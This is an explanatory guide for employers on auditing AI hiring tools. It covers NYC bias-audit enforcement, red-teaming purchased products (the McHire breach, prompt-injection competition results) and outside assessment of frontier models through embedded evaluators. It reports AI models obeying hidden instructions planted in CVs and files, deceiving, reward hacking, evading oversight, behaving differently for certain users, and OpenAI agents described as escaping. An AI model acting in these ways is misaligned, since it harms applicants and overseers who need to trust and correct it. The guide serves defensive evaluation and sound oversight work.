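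Test data caused worse problems, though only 16 per cent of the reports used them. In some audits, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, so an employer could learn nothing from the results about how its tool treats applicants. Another audit used test data that produced identical selection rates for every group.

Reports by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue contained many identical figures, which Gerchick and colleagues think probably came from shared analyses. The pooling rules may well allow this, but an applicant to one of these companies cannot tell how much of the data came from that company or whether its cut-off is fair.

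Several companies also overstated their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Since the city sets no pass mark, an employer told that a tool "passed" should ask what standard the auditor used.

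Gerchick and colleagues also found 2024 renewals for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool. Others replaced old reports at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether a tool's results are improving. An employer should save a dated copy of any audit it relies on.

### Enforcement by the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told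 to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, but had no power to rule on them. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. Both reviews covered only companies that had published something, so they provide no information about employers that use a tool and publish no audit.

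The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints, monitoring of annual audits, and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. The first refusal is hard to defend because rejected applicants may never learn that a tool was involved, so a low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers are complying.

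In 2026 the department took a tougher line in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner and gained more staff, more money and a new research division for data-driven investigations. The law firm names algorithmic decision-making among Levine's priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the city's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. These changes in priorities and resources are weaker evidence of stricter enforcement than fines for missing bias audits would be, and the law firms predicting it also sell advice on compliance. Still, an employer that skipped its audit because nobody was checking now has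 less reason to expect that to continue.

### What a good ratio leaves unexamined

A good impact ratio doesn't show that a tool can identify good employees. If an employer chose applicants by lottery, men and women would have similar selection rates and the ratio would be close to 1.00. To test whether the tool's scores are informative, the employer needs a validation study or a trial against recruiters' independent judgements. A low ratio doesn't prove that the tool is unfair, either. If a job legally requires a licence that fewer women hold, a tool that checks for the licence may select women at a lower rate for a reason the employer can justify.

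The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. An employer could publish excellent ratios while its tool rejected most applicants over 50, and the audit would not rebut an age discrimination claim like the one in *Mobley v. Workday*. An employer that has applicants' birth dates can calculate selection rates by age with the same formula. Graduation years are a less accurate substitute, since some people graduate late.

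Disability bias is harder to measure this way. Few applicants disclose a disability, and the effects of disabilities vary so much that one average would hide most of them. A ranker might penalise an employment gap caused by cancer treatment but treat a deaf applicant's CV normally. An assessor can instead repeat the career-break test with a year of medical leave.

Auditors who test only the tool also learn little about what recruiters do with its scores. Suppose the ranker selects 200 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, for a ratio of 1.00. The recruiters then accept men's high scores but look for reasons to doubt women's, and they interview 100 men and 60 women. Women get interviews at 0.60 of the men's rate, although the tool's published ratio is still 1.00. The employer can detect this by recalculating the ratio from its own records at the interview and hiring stages.

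## Red-teaming a purchased AI product

A bias audit measures how a hiring tool treats ordinary applicants, while a red team tests what the tool does when somebody tries to make it fail, such as an applicant who wants a better score or a thief who wants everyone's data. The team should attack the whole product, not only the language model inside it, because a thief will take the easiest route.

### The McDonald's hiring chatbot

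About 90 per cent of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a website where a chatbot called Olivia collects applicants' contact details and gives them a personality test. Paradox.ai supplies the chatbot. In June 2025 two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, spent a few hours looking for weaknesses. Their account on ian.sh, *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, describes how they tried to manipulate Olivia with their own instructions. This failed, apparently because the chatbot could give only preset replies.

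They then tried the login page for Paradox's staff. An old test account, with "123456" as both its username and password, gave them administrator access to a test restaurant. From there, they could open real applicants' records, because the system did not check whether the person requesting a record had a right to see it.

Carroll and Curry write that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. Paradox says in its reply, *Responsible Security Update* (2025), that the researchers downloaded seven chat records, five of which contained candidates' names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. It adds that most of the stored chat records contained no personal information, and that nobody else had used the account. The 64 million figure is therefore roughly the number of records the researchers could have reached. If Paradox is right about what those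 records contained, far fewer than 64 million people were at risk, but neither side says how many.

The password stopped working within two hours of the researchers' report, and Paradox says it fixed both faults within a few hours. It admits that its penetration tests had missed the problem and that it should have closed the account, which nobody had used since 2019. In February 2019, Paradox announced that it had passed two security audits, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 (Krebs on Security, 2025). Paradox said it did not hold its contractors to its internal security standards at the time. In June 2025, malware stole passwords from a Paradox developer's own device, including some for large customers' accounts. Paradox said few of the passwords still worked.

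A red team that tested only the chatbot would have reported that it resisted manipulation and left the applicants' records exposed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises the field for concentrating on models and neglecting the applications around them. The same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, depending on what data the product can read and what it is allowed to do. Human procedures can also create weaknesses. If the employer's helpdesk resets a recruiter's password for anyone who phones and sounds hurried, an attacker can get in without fooling the model.

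### How an engagement runs

Suppose the employer's CV ranker also stores applicants' files and emails interview invitations. Before choosing tests, the employer and the red team should list the harm an attack could cause and decide what would count as a successful attack.

| What the employer could lose | Result that would count as a successful attack | Who can probably fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' privacy | A tester logged in as one invented applicant opens another's file | Vendor |
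| An honest ranking | Hidden text raises an invented CV's score by 10 points in at least three of five runs | Vendor, perhaps with the developer |
| Control of its own email | The product writes to an address that no recruiter approved | Vendor, or the employer by removing the permission |
| Recruiters' accounts | The helpdesk resets a password without checking who is asking | Employer |

The team then agrees on the scope in writing with every company whose systems the test will touch, so that none of them suspends the testers' accounts. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording whether the testers play insiders or outsiders, which tools they can use, and whether they may deceive staff. The scope limits what the team can find. For example, a team testing McHire could not have found the old account if the scope had excluded staff login pages.

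Next, the vendor freezes the version under test, including the model, the scoring instructions and the product's permissions. If the vendor changes any of these during testing, the team cannot tell whether an attack stopped working because of the change or by chance. The team should also restore the test copy to its original state between attacks, since a file left behind by one attack can affect the next.

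During the tests, the team should check what the product did as well as what it replied. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI agent can appear to comply with an attack without carrying it out, or cause harm that its reply does not mention. For the CV ranker, the evidence of a leaked file would be in the email log. Skilled people should also follow up any odd results from automated tools.

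The team rates each weakness by how much harm it could do, how many people it could affect and how easily an attacker could use it. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes software that rates findings automatically and matches them to standard lists of AI risks. The employer should still review the ratings, because software is unlikely to account for the medical letters that some applicants attach to their CVs.

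Each finding should go to someone who can fix it, the most serious ones immediately, without waiting for the final report. Carroll and Curry found no public security contact at Paradox and "had to resort to emailing random people". An employer can avoid this by getting a name and phone number from each company before the test starts. While the vendor works on a repair, the employer may be able to reduce the danger, for example by switching off the ranker's permission to send email.

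Finally, the team repeats the attacks on the repaired version. Attacks on language models often work only some of the time, so one failed repeat is weak evidence of a repair. If an attack originally worked in half of its runs and the repair changed nothing, five independent repeats would all fail only about 3 per cent of the time. The team should also try variations, in case the vendor has blocked only the exact wording in the report.

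### Success rates in large tests

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition in which 464 people tried to mislead AI agents by planting instructions in emails, files and web pages that the agents would read. The organisers offered $40,000 in prizes and tested 13 models in 41 simulated situations. In most situations, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

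Participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. Every model failed at least once, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time.

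These rates do not predict how often attacks on a real product will succeed. Participants saw the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers seldom do. But each participant had only one message to mislead the agent, and a real attacker might have several. Newer models have also since replaced those tested. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, suggests that comparing models in this way can still help a buyer choose one. CAISI also warns that tests have to keep changing because attackers change their methods.

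Success rates are easy to misread, as an earlier competition shows. In spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4 per cent) succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an overall success rate of 12.7 per cent because it divides successes by user sessions, each of which can include many attempts.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of success rates have this kind of problem. To compare two rates, a reader needs to know what counted as success, who judged it, what the attackers were allowed to do and how many tries they had. Suppose each attempt on a product has an independent 2 per cent chance of success. A firm that counts single attempts will report 2 per cent, while a firm that makes 50 attempts at each goal,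 and counts the goal as reached if any of them works, will report about 64 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues tested four automated red-teaming services on ten working applications, including a banking assistant, an online shop and an email manager. The services included Promptfoo and Dreadnode, both the subject of acquisition deals in 2026. Each service tried three times to cause each of 46 specific security failures, and a separate program checked the application's records to see whether it had succeeded.

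The services succeeded in 21.0 to 25.4 per cent of runs. Together they caused 18 of the 46 failures at least once, and four of those came from a single successful run by a single service. None caused any of the 14 failures planned for the banking assistant, a home-automation system and a tool for managing servers. Those applications may have been secure against these attacks, or the services may not have been good enough to break them. We can't tell which from the experiment, and an employer with a clean report from one automated tool couldn't tell either. The services were also limited to one chance per run when an attack depended on planted content.

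In a contest run by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box, about 98 per cent of the 217 active participants solved the introductory task, but only about 34 per cent solved the final one, which had several layers of defence (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025, *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*). Some of the drop may have come from people losing interest over ten days. Still, the result gives buyers a reason to ask what would stop an attack that got past the model.

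### Whether red-teaming is for show

Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed recent cases of red-teaming and found significant questions about what the term means. They accepted that red-teaming can be useful, but wrote that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A vendor can truthfully say it has red-teamed its product after anything from an afternoon's work by two interns to a month's work by ten specialists.

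Official guidance on red-teaming is unsettled. *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside evaluators, does not cover red-teaming. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which is about protecting AI laboratories, warns that red-teaming can create a false sense of security when organisations give the team too few resources, restrict what it may attack or do not make sure that the flaws it finds are fixed. A buyer can check for all three problems by asking for the hours worked, the written scope and the retest results.

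Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, replies that these tests do provide evidence, but only for particular claims, and that we can calculate which ones. Suppose a red team would break into a weak product 90 per cent of the time and a sound one 10 per cent of the time. Its failure to break in is useful evidence, because that result is nine times as likely with a sound product as with a weak one (90 per cent against 10). But if the team would break into even a sound product 85 per cent of the time, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely with a sound product (15 per cent against 10). A high success rate therefore does not make a test informative unless the test also separates sound products from weak ones.

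Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and nobody knows the real ones for a particular firm. An employer can roughly estimate them by asking the vendor to plant a few known weaknesses in the test copy without telling the team. If the team misses most of them, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the team uploads 300 invented CVs containing hidden instructions, and none of the instructions improperly changes a CV's score. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 per cent, and at any higher failure rate it would be lower still. The team can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is no more than about 1 per cent.

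A failure rate of 1 per cent would mean 1,000 failures in 100,000 uses. When no trial in a test fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence. Kaur traces the result behind this approximation to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Independent trials, all clean | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% confidence) | Failures in 100,000 uses at that rate |
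|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 10 |

Whether 300 trials are enough depends on the harm. The employer might accept a worst case of 1,000 failures in 100,000 if each one moves an applicant up the ranking, but probably should not if each one sends an applicant's file to a stranger. Even after 30,000 clean trials, the worst case would still be ten such leaks in 100,000. For very rare and serious failures, it makes more sense to remove the product's ability to cause them, for example by not letting it send files at all.

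The calculation also requires the trials to be roughly independent. Suppose the team wrote ten CVs and made 30 slightly reworded copies of each. If the product always treats copies of the same CV alike, the team has in effect run ten trials, and the highest failure rate compatible with the results rises from 1 per cent to about 26 per cent. A report that gives the number of trials should also explain how they differed.

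### An attacker who adapts

Even with 300 independent trials, the bound applies only to inputs like the ones tested, and an attacker looks for inputs the testers didn't try. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 competition, 500 independent attempts have about a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. A real attacker can do better by learning from each failure.

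Applicants usually can't see their scores, which makes it harder to learn how to fool the employer's own system. But an attacker could sign up for the vendor's free trial, practise on the same product, and then send the employer one CV that works. If the attacker shares the trick online and 2,000 applicants copy it, the number of failures will depend mainly on how many people use it, and the employer can no longer estimate that number from the 1 per cent bound in the original trials.

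Replaying known attacks can be effective too. After the 2025 competition, the organisers collected successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt per goal, the models failed on 20 to 60 per cent of goals, and with ten attempts, most failed on nearly all of them.

For deliberate attacks, a description of the testers' effort is more useful than a failure rate. For example, an employer might read that two experienced testers, each working for five days with an ordinary applicant's access, could not open another applicant's file. The employer then knows what kind of attacker the product withstood, although a more skilled or patient one might still succeed.

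### When the product changes under the tester

An assessor with only black-box access cannot see which version of the product produced an answer. If the vendor updates the model on the third day of a five-day test without announcing it, the report will mix results from two versions. Sending the same 20 harmless CVs every morning and evening may reveal the change, but an update could alter the product's security without affecting those CVs' scores.

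Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send, can leave trials incomplete. If 60 of the 300 trials time out, the team has 240 clean results, which are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.25 per cent. Zhou and colleagues excluded incomplete runs from their results because a timeout does not show that the product resisted the attack. The missing trials may also differ from the completed ones. If long CVs time out most often, the team has learned little about attacks hidden in them.

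A vendor may also use more than one model, for example by sending some requests to a cheaper one at busy times. If a fifth of the team's 300 trials went to the cheaper model, only 60 of them tested it, and its failure rate could be as high as about 5 per cent. If the team worked only at night, it may not have tested the cheaper model at all. The employer should ask the vendor to record which model handled each request, and the team should spread its tests across the working day.

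Models can also behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. In August 2026 the non-profit Transluce published a study in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave models the same tasks under 280 user identities, including ordinary Americans, celebrities and well-known AI researchers. The tasks included grading another answer and responding to borderline harmful requests.

The average effects were small. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure, Claude models gave grades about 0.11 points lower out of 10 and were 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had said. The effects were larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, that confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. In a narrower test of 24 models from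 several developers, most gave lower grades when the user appeared to be Askell, though the difference was statistically significant in only about half.

Recent Claude and GPT models hardly ever mentioned the user's identity in their visible reasoning, so an assessor reading that reasoning would probably miss the effect. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, recommends sampling what a model does when it does not detect that it is being checked. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use does not reveal new problems before they happen.

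The study did not test hiring products, and a CV ranker may never include the logged-in user's identity in what it sends to its model. The employer can ask the vendor whether it does. If it does, the red team should use accounts that look like those of ordinary recruiters, since an email address at a well-known testing firm could change the behaviour the team is trying to measure.

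## Using outside assessments of the underlying model

An employer's red team can attack the CV ranker but can rarely examine the language model inside it, because neither the employer nor its assessor has a contract with the model's developer. The assessor could open its own account and query the model, but would learn little about how the developer trained it or which faults the developer already knows about. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can inspect their published weights.

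For most products, the employer has to rely on assessments that outsiders carried out by arrangement with the developer. Published assessments are free to read, but the employer did not choose the questions, and few of them concern hiring.

### What they tell a buyer, and what they omit

OpenAI arranged outside tests of whether GPT-5 could work alone on long tasks, deceive people or evade oversight, help plan laboratory work, and attack computer systems. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, supplied a test of practical virology. These tests make sense for a general-purpose model with so many users, but they don't show how GPT-5 would rank a nurse who took two years off work.

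Some findings are still useful to an employer, as these invented examples show:

| Finding about the model | Use to the employer | What the employer still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| It rarely obeys instructions hidden in documents | Tricks in CVs are less likely to work | Whether the vendor's software makes them easier or harder |
| It often pursues high marks from a grader instead of doing the task | The reasons it gives for a score deserve suspicion | Whether those reasons match the scores |
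| The developer's monitoring misses some attacks | The developer may not notice an attack on the ranker | Whether the vendor monitors its own product |
| It gives little help with biological weapons | Almost none | Everything about selection rates |

The same model can behave differently in different products. OpenAI explains that newer models use tools and work through many steps, so the software around them affects the result.

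Suppose an outside assessor finds that a model obeys hidden instructions in 2 of every 100 documents, and two vendors use that model to rank CVs. One vendor deletes invisible text before the model reads a CV, so hidden instructions almost never work on its product. The other tells the model to follow any notes the applicant has included, so hidden instructions often work. The 2 per cent figure is therefore wrong for both products. The developer's assessor could hardly have tested both, because it is difficult to predict how people will use an AI system in different settings, as the Center for Democracy and Technology observes.

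The assessed version may also differ from the one on sale. OpenAI gave the GPT-5 evaluators early checkpoints (copies saved during the model's development), and further training can change the model before customers get it.

### What evaluators could see

As of January 2026, most outside assessments relied on public information and on products anybody could use, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers that gave assessors more access negotiated each contract individually and rarely published the terms. When evaluators reported no problems, readers often couldn't tell whether the contract had limited where they looked.

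Timing was another limit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says this is not enough for three reasons. A model can do harm while the developer uses it internally, long before customers can use it. Many risks depend on the developer's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may notice that it is being tested.

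Apollo sells evaluation work and would benefit from more access, but outsiders can easily verify its second reason. Querying a finished model, however many times, cannot reveal whether the developer's staff read the alerts from their monitoring software.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can support. At the lower levels, the auditor depends on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The auditor relies less on the company's word at the higher levels and examines the whole company.

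| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice; recommended as a starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
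| AAL-3 | The same range of risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring catches attacks hidden in uploaded files. At AAL-1, an auditor might upload some attacks and accept the developer's word that customers get the same monitoring. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read the alert records and interview the people who handle them. Only at AAL-4 could the auditor rule out that the developer had forged the records or improved the monitoring just for the audit.

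The levels measure confidence in the audit, so a high level doesn't mean the developer did well. An AAL-2 audit could conclude that the monitoring is useless. If a vendor advertises "an AAL-2 audited model", the employer knows how rigorous the audit was but still needs to know what it found. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its title.

AAL-1 was the best existing practice, so many assessments that vendors cite probably fall below it. The highest levels are not yet achievable, so an employer has to accept that the developer may have misled its auditor. This is usually tolerable for a CV ranker, because the employer can test the product's effect on applicants directly. A buyer that planned to let a model control a power station would be less able to rely on its own tests.

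Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as a company's governance, with new reviews after a release or a serious incident. An employer could then check whether the conditions still held on the day it signed, instead of relying only on the report's date.

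### When developers think outsiders should look

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, takes a narrower view. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as a complement to developers' internal work, not a replacement, to be used "where appropriate". The Forum considers it most valuable when a model is near or past a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. It can also help when the safeguards are new, or when a subject such as biological weapons requires expertise or classified data that the developer lacks.

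The Forum distinguishes three functions of outside assessment, and an employer reading a report should work out which one it served. In a confirmation exercise, outsiders check the developer's own tests, perhaps by rerunning them. Rerunning tests is worthwhile when a developer reports that a model falls just short of a dangerous threshold, because a small change in the wording of the prompts may push the result past it. In a robustness exercise, outsiders apply their own methods. In supplementation, they provide the developer with expertise or extra staff. Supplementation can improve a model a great deal, but it gives an outside reader the least reason for trust, because the outsiders mostly help the developer with its tests.

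Brundage and colleagues want auditing to be normal for all frontier AI, while the Forum's members would decide case by case. The Forum fairly points out that few organisations can do this work securely and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. Brundage and colleagues also count the shortage of auditors among the most urgent problems. But the Forum's approach is weak because it lets the developer judge when its own model needs checking. If a model has no outside assessment, the employer cannot tell whether the model was nowhere near a threshold or the developer preferred not to ask for one.

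### Access terms in one investigation

The August 2026 review of OpenAI's agents, whose agreed scope left out how the agents' behaviour arose in training, is a well-documented case of a developer setting the terms. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, describe what the three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, had to work with:

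- They had six days for more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million other messages, so they could not read everything. They relied on one of OpenAI's own models for much of the analysis, and that model had taken part in the events.
- They could not query the unreleased model behind 95 per cent of the agents.
- They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the activity began weeks earlier and continued afterwards.
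- A much more complete set of data reached them only near the end. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that their understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" once they had it.

Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI with inviting respected outsiders at all, and accept that it may have had legitimate reasons for the limits. They object that the company under investigation chose the investigators and decided what they saw.

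If the visit had ended two days earlier, before the late data arrived, the same three people might have published a different account in good faith. For a buyer, the names on a report are therefore weak evidence of its quality unless the report also describes the time, data and models its authors had.

### Offers of employee-like access

In September 2026, several developers offered to go much further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

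Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly promised "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems the same day, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Miles Brundage and staff of several firms that do this work. They set five conditions:

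1. Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No developer owns them, has other significant business with them, or makes their pay depend on the findings.
2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak to the developer's board without a filter. The developer may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
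4. Developers do not retaliate, and evaluators can count on their funding after an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with employees.

The fifth condition makes an exception for customers' sensitive data, which includes the CVs that the employer's applicants upload. Even an ideal embedded evaluator would therefore probably not see how the model treats those applicants. The employer should welcome that limit, since it has to protect their privacy, but no amount of access inside the developer can replace the employer's own bias tests.

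### Who was inside by December

On 15 October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation include embedded evaluators as well as testing and auditing.

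OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They cover specialised subjects, and the last column gives an opinion on what each could offer a buyer like the employer.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Possible use to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | A warning before it gives a product power to act alone |
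| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training that rewards a model for successful attempts), including faults that OpenAI's tests missed | Ideas for faults to test in the product |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A reason to trust or doubt the results that OpenAI publishes |
| Goodfire | The model's internal activity during training | Little directly; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

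Two pilots place outside assessors inside OpenAI, but an employer signing a contract in December 2026 cannot yet read their findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months, so the team's findings are unlikely to be complete before spring 2027. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its staff spending six weeks on site.

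Critics say that OpenAI's programme is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx argues that access to employees matters because they tell an evaluator what it has missed.

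OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes access terms that cover model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is far more access than outsiders usually had a year earlier, but less than an employee has, because an employee can check a suspicion in another team's files without renegotiating the scope of the work. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

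The independence of some assessors is also open to question. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, but also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that sum is some evidence of independence. Accenture advises businesses on technology, so a reader may want to check whether it has other significant dealings with Anthropic. The Evaluator Forum's first condition would exclude a firm that does.

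### Capture and redaction

The people most worried about embedding auditors fear that social ties will weaken their independence. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors who have a badge, a desk and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

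Amodei's comparison with banks only partly answers this. A bank supervisor works for the state, and the bank cannot end the relationship after a harsh report, whereas an embedded evaluator is there at the AI company's invitation. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and the Evaluator Forum's second condition also helps, because several teams are harder to win over than one. But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all, so an evaluator that keeps its distance from the staff gives up its best source of information.

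The argument over redaction is about who decides what the public reads. Amodei reserved Anthropic's right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but said the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo replied that a company that starts by reserving this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

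Chiodo's objection goes too far if it means that no redaction is acceptable. The Evaluator Forum's signatories, who want strong evaluations, also accept redactions to protect intellectual property and security. A report that explained exactly how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. Redactions differ in practice in how long they last, how narrow the grounds for them are, and whether readers learn that something is missing.

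Apollo's terms with OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes them, are fairly good on what OpenAI can have removed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removal affects its conclusions. For example, if Apollo concludes that OpenAI's monitoring misses a type of covert behaviour and removes the examples at OpenAI's request, it can still give readers the conclusion and warn them that they cannot check it.

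The rule about conversations is stricter. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo has to find the gap in the records or get OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company a say over the kind of evidence that Chiodo and Von Arx value most.

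Neither side has much evidence yet, because embedding is only weeks old. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reasonably proposes judging it later by whether evaluators had enough access, whether they had enough resources, and whether their findings influenced the developer's decisions. The last is the most revealing and the hardest for an outsider to see. Double-blind tests, such as the one on Google's Gemini, might remove some of the conflict over secrets, but only for questions that an evaluator can settle by running code.

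### What the rules require

Most of the access described so far depends on a developer's goodwill, but several rules and commitments may make it more regular. The California row describes the text of SB 813 as of summer 2026.

| Rule | Access | Who selects the assessor | Publication | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Adequate access, information and time for qualified evaluators | Developer | No retaliation against evaluators who publish, on certain conditions | Voluntary; in use since 2025 |
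| Illinois SB 315 | The statute sets requirements | Developer hires an independent auditor | The statute sets requirements | Yearly audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Standards to come from working groups | State agency designates qualified organisations | Designated organisations report yearly | Agency must act by 1 January 2028 |
| White House Accord | Each company has set its own terms so far | Developer | Each company has set its own terms so far | 31 December 2026 |

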